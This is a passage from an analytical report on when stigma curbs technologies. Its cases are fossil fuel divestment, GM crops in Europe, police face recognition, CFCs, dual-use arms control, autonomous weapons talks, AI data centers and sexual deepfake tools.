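Divestment works only if the share price falls far enough, and other investors prevent that. As soon as oil shares become slightly cheap, investors without moral objections sell some of their other shares to buy more oil shares. A small discount is enough to attract them because large groups of shares tend to rise and fall together, so the swap hardly changes their risk.

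The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large the discount has to be. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, compare a market where everyone will hold any share with one where some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares. The boycott widens the gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies by approximately:

ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

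- ΔR is the expected return on dirty shares minus the expected return on clean ones when some investors boycott. ΔR* is the same difference when nobody does, so the left side is the extra cost that the boycott imposes.
- MRP is the market risk premium, the additional return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset.
- V is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value.
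- γ (gamma) is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to boycotters. Dividing it by 1 − γ compares their money with everyone else's, since everyone else has to buy what they sell.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the dirty shares' ups and downs that clean shares cannot reproduce.

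For the American market, the two economists used a risk premium of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.93. They counted a company as dirty if a well-known ethical index left it out, which made V 27 percent. They set γ at 2 percent, the share of mutual fund money in ethical funds. The result is:

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045

That is about 0.45 basis points, or 0.0045 percentage points (Berk and van Binsbergen give 0.44 basis points). Even if the whole increase fell on the oil company, investors would demand 8.0045 percent instead of 8. The field's value would drop by about $60,000, and the company would still develop it.

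The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. Industry groups that promote ethical investing put γ as high as 33 percent, which raises the effect to about 11 basis points and leaves the field worth $104.8 million. By the same formula, the company would cancel this project only if investors with about 70 percent of all the money joined the boycott. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in an article summarizing the research, conclude that socially responsible investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

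Boycotting a smaller industry has even less effect. If the industry were 1 percent of the market and its correlation with other shares only 0.5, a boycott by 2 percent of investors would add less than a tenth of a basis point. The formula assumes the boycotted shares are about as volatile as the market. If they were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large but still tiny.

The economists also checked how share prices changed when companies entered or left the ethical index between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by about 0.24 percent when companies joined, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is useful, but it is a mild test of stigma because leaving an index is much less embarrassing than being targeted by a campaign.

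Not everyone accepts that the effect is negligible. In a model by the economist Zerbib, shares that some investors exclude must offer two kinds of extra return because fewer investors remain to hold them. The models predict an effect in the same direction but differ on its size, which depends on how easily other investors can take on the excluded shares. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a paper on investors who move only part of their money toward cleaner companies, still cites Berk and van Binsbergen as a reason to question whether this helps those companies grow.

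Refusing to give a company new money could hurt it more than selling its existing shares, though usually only if few other investors would provide the money. Neither does much harm to oil companies that pay for most new projects out of their own earnings, but AI developers that depend on new investment may be more exposed.

### Politicians, lenders and recruits

Ansar and colleagues concluded in 2013 that divestment would barely affect share prices, but thought it could still seriously damage fossil fuel companies. In their account, selling the shares matters mostly for the publicity it creates. A stigmatized company can lose job applicants, suppliers, customers and public contracts, and politicians avoid it. Investors with no moral objection may then sell too, because they expect new taxes or regulations to reduce profits.

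"Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign" gives the most weight to legislation, and reports that almost every divestment campaign it reviewed succeeded in getting restrictive laws passed. American investors sold shares in companies that operated in South Africa, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions on the apartheid government. A campaign over the killings in Darfur led to a law on investment in Sudan in 2007. But a public angry enough to make universities sell shares is probably also angry enough to make legislators act, so the share sales may have contributed less than this sequence suggests.

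Ansar and colleagues' best evidence about lenders also comes from South Africa. By one estimate, American bank loans to the country fell from $4.7 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion at the end of 1985, though another study put the 1985 figure at only $1.3 billion. In August 1985, Chase Manhattan told its South African customers that it would not renew their loans, and most other American banks soon followed. The government could not easily borrow elsewhere and had to impose exchange controls. The banks may have worried more about unrest and default than about their reputations. Still, a few banks can cut off a borrower, which thousands of shareholders cannot do, and Ansar and colleagues advised campaigners to concentrate on lenders.

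Their evidence on recruitment is weaker. They cite Vergne's study of arms makers, which mainly concerns public criticism. They also suggest that stigma could make ExxonMobil as cheap as Rosneft, a Russian oil company that pumped slightly more oil but was worth $88 billion to Exxon's $407 billion. But investors had other reasons to value a company controlled by the Russian government less, so the comparison is weak evidence of how stigma would affect Exxon.

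Later evidence for the theory about lenders is mixed. In 2021 many of the world's largest banks joined an alliance that promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions. The same year, Texas passed a law to penalize financial firms that boycotted fossil fuel companies. The six largest American banks left the alliance around the end of 2024, and it closed in October 2025. The banks had responded to political pressure, as the theory predicts, but the fossil fuel industry was able to apply it too.

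Ansar and colleagues expected coal to suffer more than other fuels, because coal companies are smaller and their shares and products are harder to sell. Storebrand, a Scandinavian asset manager with $74 billion, had already begun divesting by selling its coal shares. Coal has declined in some countries. It generated about half of American electricity in 2005 and about a sixth in 2023, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. Cheap gas caused most of the decline in the United States, and a carbon price and renewable energy caused much of it in Britain. But world coal use reached a record in 2024, because growing economies in Asia used more electricity. Stigma led universities to sell their shares and probably helped to pass some climate laws, but it explains little of the change in how much fuel people burn.

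### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners achieved much more against genetically modified crops. They called the plants unnatural and risky, and they also targeted Monsanto, the American company that sold the best-known seeds. These crops are a large business elsewhere, and farmers plant roughly 200 million hectares a year, mostly soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, and mostly in the Americas. Farmers in the European Union grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

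Shoppers could easily switch to unmodified food. The early genetically modified crops resisted insects or survived weedkiller, which helped farmers but did not benefit the people eating the food. The timing also helped the campaigners. American modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and the public had little trust in official promises about food safety. Supermarkets began removing modified ingredients within a few years because ordinary ones cost them little more.

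Governments then made the rejection nearly permanent. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops, which more than half did. According to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026), approval under the old rules could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million. Seed companies had little reason to spend that much on a crop that supermarkets would refuse.

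Stigma explains more of what happened to genetically modified crops than it does for tobacco or fossil fuels. Researchers have not confirmed that eating an approved modified crop made anyone ill, and many of the farmers who were free to plant the seeds chose to. Europe also imports huge amounts of soy for animal feed, much of it modified, which counts against the explanation that it was protecting its farmers from foreign competition. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on that feed need no label, and European shoppers ate them while rejecting food they could see was modified.

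In 2026 the EU partly reversed course with a law on plants made with new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave final approval on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law creates two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as ordinary plants once officials confirm that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorization under the old rules.

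At Parliament's request, the law excludes plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide from the easier category, however small the genetic change. Those two traits first made modified crops profitable, and were the ones critics most associated with Monsanto. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that organic farmers may not use plants from either category and that member states can still ban cultivation of those in the stricter one. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the law also offers no new route for gene-edited farm animals.

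Legislators thus left the stigma on the old crops but spared most of the new ones. Inf'OGM, a French organization critical of genetic engineering, says the law deregulates the vast majority of "new GMOs." The law will not apply until 2028, so it is too early to know whether shoppers will accept the distinction. Parliament argued for it by citing drought, pesticides and dependence on imports, which gave Europeans reasons they had not had in the 1990s to want the technology.

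### Face recognition after 2020

Campaigners against face recognition mostly targeted police use of it and the companies that sold it to the police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mug shots (Fortune, 2020). Civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but it refused for two years.

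George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 changed that within weeks. On June 8 IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its face recognition. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law, according to Reuters' *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand* (2020).

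Stigma explains these decisions better than any other cause. No law had changed, the software was no less accurate than in May, and all three companies acted during the largest protests against the police in decades. They also gave up very little, since face recognition brought in a few billion dollars a year worldwide, divided among many suppliers, while Amazon alone took in $386 billion in 2020.

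The promises were narrow, and some were narrower than they first looked. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. But the pause only stops police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations, and the words "criminal investigations" first appeared in archived copies of Amazon's terms about two weeks after the announcement. In January 2024, reporters found that the FBI was using Rekognition. The Justice Department's public summary mentioned searching images for nudity, weapons and explosives but not faces, and Amazon denied that it had relaxed its rule.

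IBM went back on more of its promise when it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government in 2023 to build a national biometrics system. The system will let police and immigration officers compare a photograph with a whole database. Wilding notes in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM itself had described this kind of matching in September 2020 as the type most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. Much as Motorola did with its chips, IBM kept the distinction that suited it, replying that the system does not break its commitment because it cannot pick faces out of live video.

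Police forces could always buy facial recognition elsewhere. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* reported in 2020 that other companies were still serving them. One was Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites. Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview and wanted six accounts for finding missing people. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that scans a face to check immigration status.

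British police have openly expanded their use of live facial recognition. A six-month trial in Croydon, in south London, used cameras on lampposts to compare passersby with a watchlist. More than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes plans to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted the police to wait for a law and pointed to a man arrested after a false match.

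The British government has since promised the law but does not want the police to wait for it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes an independent watchdog, compulsory testing for bias and a rule that police may use live cameras only where they think wanted people could be. It also mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and calls face recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The government apparently does not consider the technology shameful. Six years after the pauses, three companies had lost a small line of business because of the stigma, and the police had more face recognition than before.

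### Conditions that recur

Governments have removed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) more completely than any other product, although CFCs never carried much stigma. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, and in 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer. Americans began buying fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays, for which manufacturers already had other propellants. The CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, so companies kept making them, and hardly anyone was ashamed of owning a refrigerator. After governments agreed to limit production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs and developed replacements to sell. Countries that joined the protocol have since phased out nearly all production.

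Comparing CFCs with the four stigmatized products shows which conditions came with lasting change.

| Product | Substitute | Visible victims | Harm to the user | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Partial, such as vapes and nicotine gum | Many | Severe | Taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free places |
| Fossil fuels | Good for electricity, weaker for flying and steel | Many, but hard to trace to one company | Some, from polluted air | Uneven between countries |
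| Modified crops in Europe | Ordinary seed | None confirmed | Feared | Strict, loosened in 2026 |
| Face recognition for police | Slower detective work, but many rival sellers | A few wrongly arrested people | None to the police | Patchy |
| CFCs | Good by about 1990 | Few, mostly forecast | Small and shared by everyone | Worldwide |

Whether stigma works seems to depend most on whether the product has a substitute. European supermarkets could drop modified soy and refrigerator makers could drop CFCs without losing customers, and Germany could do without its reactors. Substitutes also matter to producers, because DuPont and the cigarette makers could earn money from the products that replaced their old ones.

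Visible victims help a campaign, but they are less essential than the landmine campaign suggests. Opponents of genetically modified crops had none and still prevailed in Europe for a quarter of a century, partly because the crops had no visible benefits for shoppers. Campaigners against fossil fuels can point to many deaths in heat waves, but no doctor can attribute a particular death to a particular company's oil, and everyone who might be angry about the deaths also uses fossil fuels.

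Who defends a product depends partly on whether it harms its users. Smokers had reason to want protection from cigarettes, and European shoppers thought they needed protection from genetically modified food. Face recognition puts people at risk of false arrest, but those people are not its customers. The police officers who use it bear none of that risk, so they have no personal reason to give it up.

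When a company gives up sales because of stigma, its competitors can take them unless a law binds them too. After Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stepped back from facial recognition in 2020, their rivals could take the orders, so Amazon and Microsoft wanted Congress to set rules for everyone. Congress had still not done so in September 2026. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that lawmakers reintroduced a bill that month to stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance systems without Congress's explicit permission.

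## Why is a technology without a clear military boundary hard to stigmatize?

Outsiders could not easily tell whether the FBI was using Amazon's software to look for faces or for guns. Arms negotiators have had the same trouble for more than a century, because a factory, rocket or chemical that serves an army often looks just like a civilian one.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why governments have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. It notes that nearly every weapon has some civilian use. Artillery can set off avalanches safely, for example, and armored vehicles can carry valuables. Because the label "dual-use" therefore explains little by itself, the paper rates each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration.

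### Two scales

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, by four things: what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, whether armies deploy it in a recognizable way, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Heavy guns and thick armor make a battleship easy to recognize, but a dish of bacteria could belong to a vaccine laboratory or a weapons program.

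Integration, or how widely armies and the economy use a technology, depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is. Nuclear technology is very important but has low integration, because it has few uses, is expensive and is usually kept separate from other technologies. Drones have high integration because they are cheap and both soldiers and businesses have found many uses for them.

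Cheating is easy when the military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, so other governments want to inspect closely. But if the technology is also used throughout a country's military and economy, close inspection is dangerous because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. After the First World War, the Allies tried to stop Germany from making heavy weapons, but many of some 7,000 German factories could produce both military and civilian goods. The arms maker Rheinmetall built artillery under cover of railway work. Allied inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

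### What happened to twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe applied the two scales to 24 weapons technologies. Because some of these technologies changed over time, they had 29 cases to sort into four combinations.

| Combination | Cases | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits in the 1970s without inspections |
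| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Warships between the world wars | Limits without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Anti-satellite weapons | Three rounds of talks and no treaty |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit when they stopped looking like space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft. So the Americans asked to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centers. The United States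 dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

Warships were recognizable from the start. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and each government relied on its own intelligence to catch cheating. This suited them all because foreign inspectors in a shipyard could have learned about many other vessels.

Governments needed inspectors for nuclear technology because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections to steal reactor technology. They did not raise any wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

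Anti-satellite weapons are hard to distinguish from other spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, since systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and companies.

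Vaynman and Volpe call this last combination the "dead zone." It also includes cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because nobody can verify compliance.

The other combinations did not guarantee success. Of the six technologies that had few uses but whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles never came under an agreement. The largest group, which was widely used but easy to tell apart, contains lasers and conventional explosives, which include mines. Governments agreed to limit both and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. So neither weapon in the best-known successful campaigns was in the dead zone.

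Five cases are not many, and governments were probably never very eager for a treaty on military trucks. The ratings are also judgments made without a formula. But Vaynman and Volpe tried not to favor their theory. They left out electricity, engines and other technologies that would have fallen in the dead zone, on the grounds that governments had little reason to limit them. They also claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other conditions are the same.

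### Where chemical weapons fit

Chemical weapons don't fit the theory well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly universal membership and routine inspections, even though chemical weapons seem to belong in the dead zone, since civilian and military chemicals are hard to tell apart and the chemical industry supplies almost every other industry.

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately. Their code book labels a technology "mixed" if it is common in one realm and rare in the other. Chemical weapons rate low on military integration, because only specialized units used them, and high on civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe then group them with nuclear technology, as technologies that have few uses but whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

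Vaynman and Volpe apply the same rule to other technologies, so it does not seem to be a way to hide a counterexample. They count artillery and armored vehicles as widely used because these are common in armies, even though they are rare in civilian life. The military rating decides in both cases because Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments protect their armed forces before their industries. The history of the convention supports this assumption. An inspector in a chemical plant could learn trade secrets but not much about tanks or submarines, and the companies negotiated protection for the trade secrets.

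Chemical weapons therefore fit the theory, but they also show that a huge civilian industry is not enough to put a technology in the dead zone. The technology probably also has to be widespread in the armed forces. Artificial intelligence is likely to meet both conditions.

### Why shame needs a recognizable act

Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about verification, meaning whether governments can check each other's promises without revealing too much. It does not cover stigma, which can succeed even where verification fails. Biological weapons are in the dead zone, yet they are among the most stigmatized weapons.

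The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because people do catch anthrax that way. The stigma was strong enough to make Soviet leaders lie about the cause, which the government did not admit until 1992, but it did not make them end the program.

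People can stigmatize an act only if they can identify it, but critics can wait until an attack happens, whereas inspectors have to recognize preparations for one. A tank of chlorine does not by itself show that anyone is planning an attack, but a chlorine cylinder on an apartment building full of dead people is strong evidence that one took place. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas therefore covered what Vaynman and Volpe describe as the most observable part of the problem.

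Governments that cannot check what AI others own could instead make rules about what others do with it. But nobody can respond to a violation of such rules until the damage is done.

High integration also makes a technology harder to stigmatize, because a widespread military technology, like a popular product, has many users with a reason to defend it, and they work in every branch of an army. Negotiators were still able to ban blinding lasers, even though lasers were widely used, because they could describe the forbidden weapon precisely enough that no surgeon or tank crew felt accused. A campaign against a common technology is much less likely to succeed if it cannot separate the shameful use from the ordinary ones.

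### Why "killer robots" are harder to shame than landmines

Autonomous weapons are a good test because campaigners have tried to stigmatize them with the methods that worked against landmines. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and other veterans of the landmine campaign helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in 2013. They wanted a ban before armies came to depend on the technology.

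Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that the old strategy would not transfer well.

Autonomy is harder to stigmatize than landmines because it is a function, not a distinct object that campaigners can show on camera. Engineers can add it to a drone, a tank or a ship's gun, sometimes just by changing the software. Militaries already use it for defense. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because sailors would often react too slowly. A ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets would cover the Phalanx, which hardly anyone thinks is shameful to use.

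Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury. Mines were known for the legs they took off, and lasers would have been known for burned retinas. A person killed by a drone that picked its own target has the same wounds as one killed by a drone with a human operator. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 percent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan, but adds that humans still control such weapons, if only remotely. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), campaigners say that armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Photographs of the victims could not settle whether they are right. The best evidence would be in the weapon's software and records, which belong to the army that fired it.

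There is also no sharp line between good and bad autonomy in weapons. Many arrangements fall between a pilot who picks every target and a machine that finds and attacks targets on its own. An officer might approve a list of targets that software has drawn up, or have ten seconds to cancel an attack. Campaigners could tell people that no landmine was acceptable, but they cannot easily say the same of all automation in weapons, and people disagree about how much is disgraceful.

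Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too much on an argument inherited from landmines, that the weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers. Computers might eventually learn to do this, though mines never will. If autonomous weapons one day made fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers, the argument would support using them. The Pentagon had tried to defend landmines in the same way, by promising smarter ones.

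They recommended that campaigners stop asking for a ban on a category of weapons and instead demand a duty to keep humans in control of the use of force. The main argument for this duty would be human dignity. On this view, a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so letting it decide whom to kill treats the victim as an object, however accurate the machine is.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) now makes a similar argument. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was wrong in itself and "not something that you can fix with better technology." Hinds also pointed out that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot answer for a violation of the laws of war.

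A duty of human control solves part of the problem. It applies to every weapon, so nobody has to list the forbidden ones. The Phalanx could remain legal if sailors decide when to switch it on and can switch it off. The duty also gives people an act to condemn: handing the decision to kill to a machine.

But outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone has done this. An army can have an officer approve hundreds of targets an hour and say that a human was in control. The Pentagon's own policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," so American officials can claim to meet the standard without changing anything. Chemical inspectors can check stocks and sales records, but inspectors of human control would need to see how an army's targeting software works and how long its officers took over each decision. Few armies would show them, so the disclosure problem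 that Vaynman and Volpe describe applies here too.

### Did the campaign go too far?

The political scientists Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek argue that heavy stigmatization of autonomous weapons backfired. They reject the assumption that more stigma always helps a disarmament campaign.

The phrase "killer robots" makes people think of machines from films, and a government can sincerely condemn those while it buys drones that find their own targets. Frightening descriptions may also make the weapons sound effective, which could lead a worried general to want them. Campaigners could show what landmines had already done to people, but for autonomous weapons they had to rely mostly on predictions, which officials could dismiss as science fiction.

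Campaigners can reply that the stigma is working, that they have won over most of the world, and that a few military powers are using a procedural rule to resist it. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on "an instrument" on these weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. In a British poll that month, 94 percent supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. The UN secretary-general and Pope Leo have also backed the ICRC's call for binding rules.

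The campaigners explain the deadlock better. The United States and Russia have obvious military reasons to avoid binding rules, and softer language would probably not have changed their positions. Both also stayed out of the landmine treaty, even though that campaign faced no accusations of relying on science fiction.

Even so, the support is weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the British poll, campaigns for a treaty, and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose "controlling" a weapon. The UN resolution did not say that the instrument had to be binding. The campaign itself counted 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are at least open to negotiating one.

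### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum where they banned blinding lasers but could not agree to ban landmines. The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) describes a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and produce a draft treaty the same year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower schedule, with a draft by 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources."

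*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia held up a meeting on AI weapons on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then suggested five more years of talks about voluntary guidelines. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the main proposal to show that they had not agreed on it. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, they were considering a text that proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

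The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." Governments will decide afterward whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward," while one campaigner called it a "nothing burger." The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

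Russia and the United States were the most visible opponents of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred to speak of an "international instrument." Of these countries, only Russia, the United States and Israel had voted against the UN resolution three weeks earlier. The others had not been willing to oppose it openly, which suggests the stigma has some force, but it was too weak to make them accept a legal limit on their own armies.

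Among the opponents, Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States wanted voluntary norms. A government can take either position without defending killing by machine, so neither exposes it to much shame. The Pentagon stopped calling the Claymore a landmine when mines became shameful, but it is not embarrassed by the word "autonomous". In October, a month before the conference, it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

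Løvold concludes that governments that want legal rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty would avoid the Russian veto but, like the landmine treaty, could affect Russia and the United States only through their reputations. Reputational pressure worked fairly well for mines, which clearance teams can dig up and often trace to a manufacturer. Outsiders would find it much harder to prove that a country had broken a rule on human control. The treaty might still influence its members and the companies that supply them.

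The campaign may also get harder over time. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy autonomous weapons easily or even build them. The more armies and suppliers rely on the technology, the more people will have a reason to say there is nothing shameful about it.

### Data centers anyone can see

Most of the hardware used for advanced AI is easier to find than the software in a drone. Companies train their largest models on clusters of many thousands of chips, which need huge buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. A foreign government could spot such a site by satellite.

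The computer scientist Mark Daley pointed out in August 2026 that large training clusters are visible but serve both civilian and military work. A satellite image therefore can't show what a site is for. A company can train a customer service model in a building one month and a military planning model the next, without changing anything on the outside. It may not even need two models, since the same one can do both jobs.

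Vaynman and Volpe rate computer chips and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. These ratings define the dead zone. They left both out of their 24 technologies because neither is a weapon. They expect AI itself to be just as difficult, since any sign of military use would be hidden in software that governments would refuse to show.

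Data centers are visible, but their military work is hard to distinguish from their civilian work. American officials had a similar problem in 1962, when they could find Soviet launch sites but could not tell which rockets were for war. Missiles later moved into silos and became recognizable. There is no obvious reason for military AI to move into separate buildings, and a finished model can run far from the cluster that trained it. The visibility of data centers would therefore give little help to a campaign against the military use of AI. It would be more useful to a campaign against all very large training runs, which would not have to distinguish military from civilian work.

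## What in frontier AI could a campaign stigmatize?

A campaign against frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could stigmatize AI as a whole, particular uses of it, the attempt to build superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), or the companies and people who build frontier models. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the landmine, a physical object that campaigners could hold up and say nobody should own.

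| Target | Can an outsider recognize it? | Who is harmed | Who profits | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | Data centers, yes; AI inside other software, often not | Workers who lose jobs, neighbors of data centers | The industry and more than a billion users | Very little |
| A use, such as sexual deepfakes | Usually, from the images | The people in the pictures | Small websites, some general image services | All other image generation |
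| Building superintelligence | Only indirectly, by the size of a training run | Possibly everyone | A few companies and their investors | Today's models, if the definition is narrow |
| Companies and their staff | Yes, by name | Depends on the accusation | Owners, staff and customers | Everything, unless a law follows |

### AI as a whole

The easiest part of AI to protest against is the data center. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The cause also has supporters on the right, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

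Much of this opposition is about electricity, water and land, and people can hate a data center while using a chatbot every day. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A company can address that concern by building its own power plant or moving to another county, without changing the models it trains.

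Stigmatizing AI itself would mean telling the people who use it that they are doing something shameful. Climate activists avoided this problem by targeting oil companies instead of drivers. AI also has no clear boundary. It filters spam and reads medical scans, and few people would know which programs on their phones the stigma covered.

### Tools for making sexual deepfakes

A use of AI is much easier to condemn when it has an identifiable victim. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate can now use software to produce a sexual image of her. Hardly anyone defends this in public, and lawmakers acted quickly against it.

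The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers both real photographs and AI fakes, so defendants gain nothing from the fact that viewers can no longer tell the two apart. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's complaint, but the act doesn't restrict the AI tools used to make the fakes.

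Britain and the European Union have targeted image-generating tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Act of 2026 criminalizes making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for producing sexual images of children. In December 2025 British ministers also promised to ban "nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear nude. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a similar ban to the AI Act and gave companies until December to comply.

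These are purpose-based bans. A program that removes strangers from a beach photograph works in much the same way as one that removes a swimsuit, but the law forbids only the second. The banned business is also small. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated in 2025 that 85 nudification sites together earned at most $36 million a year.

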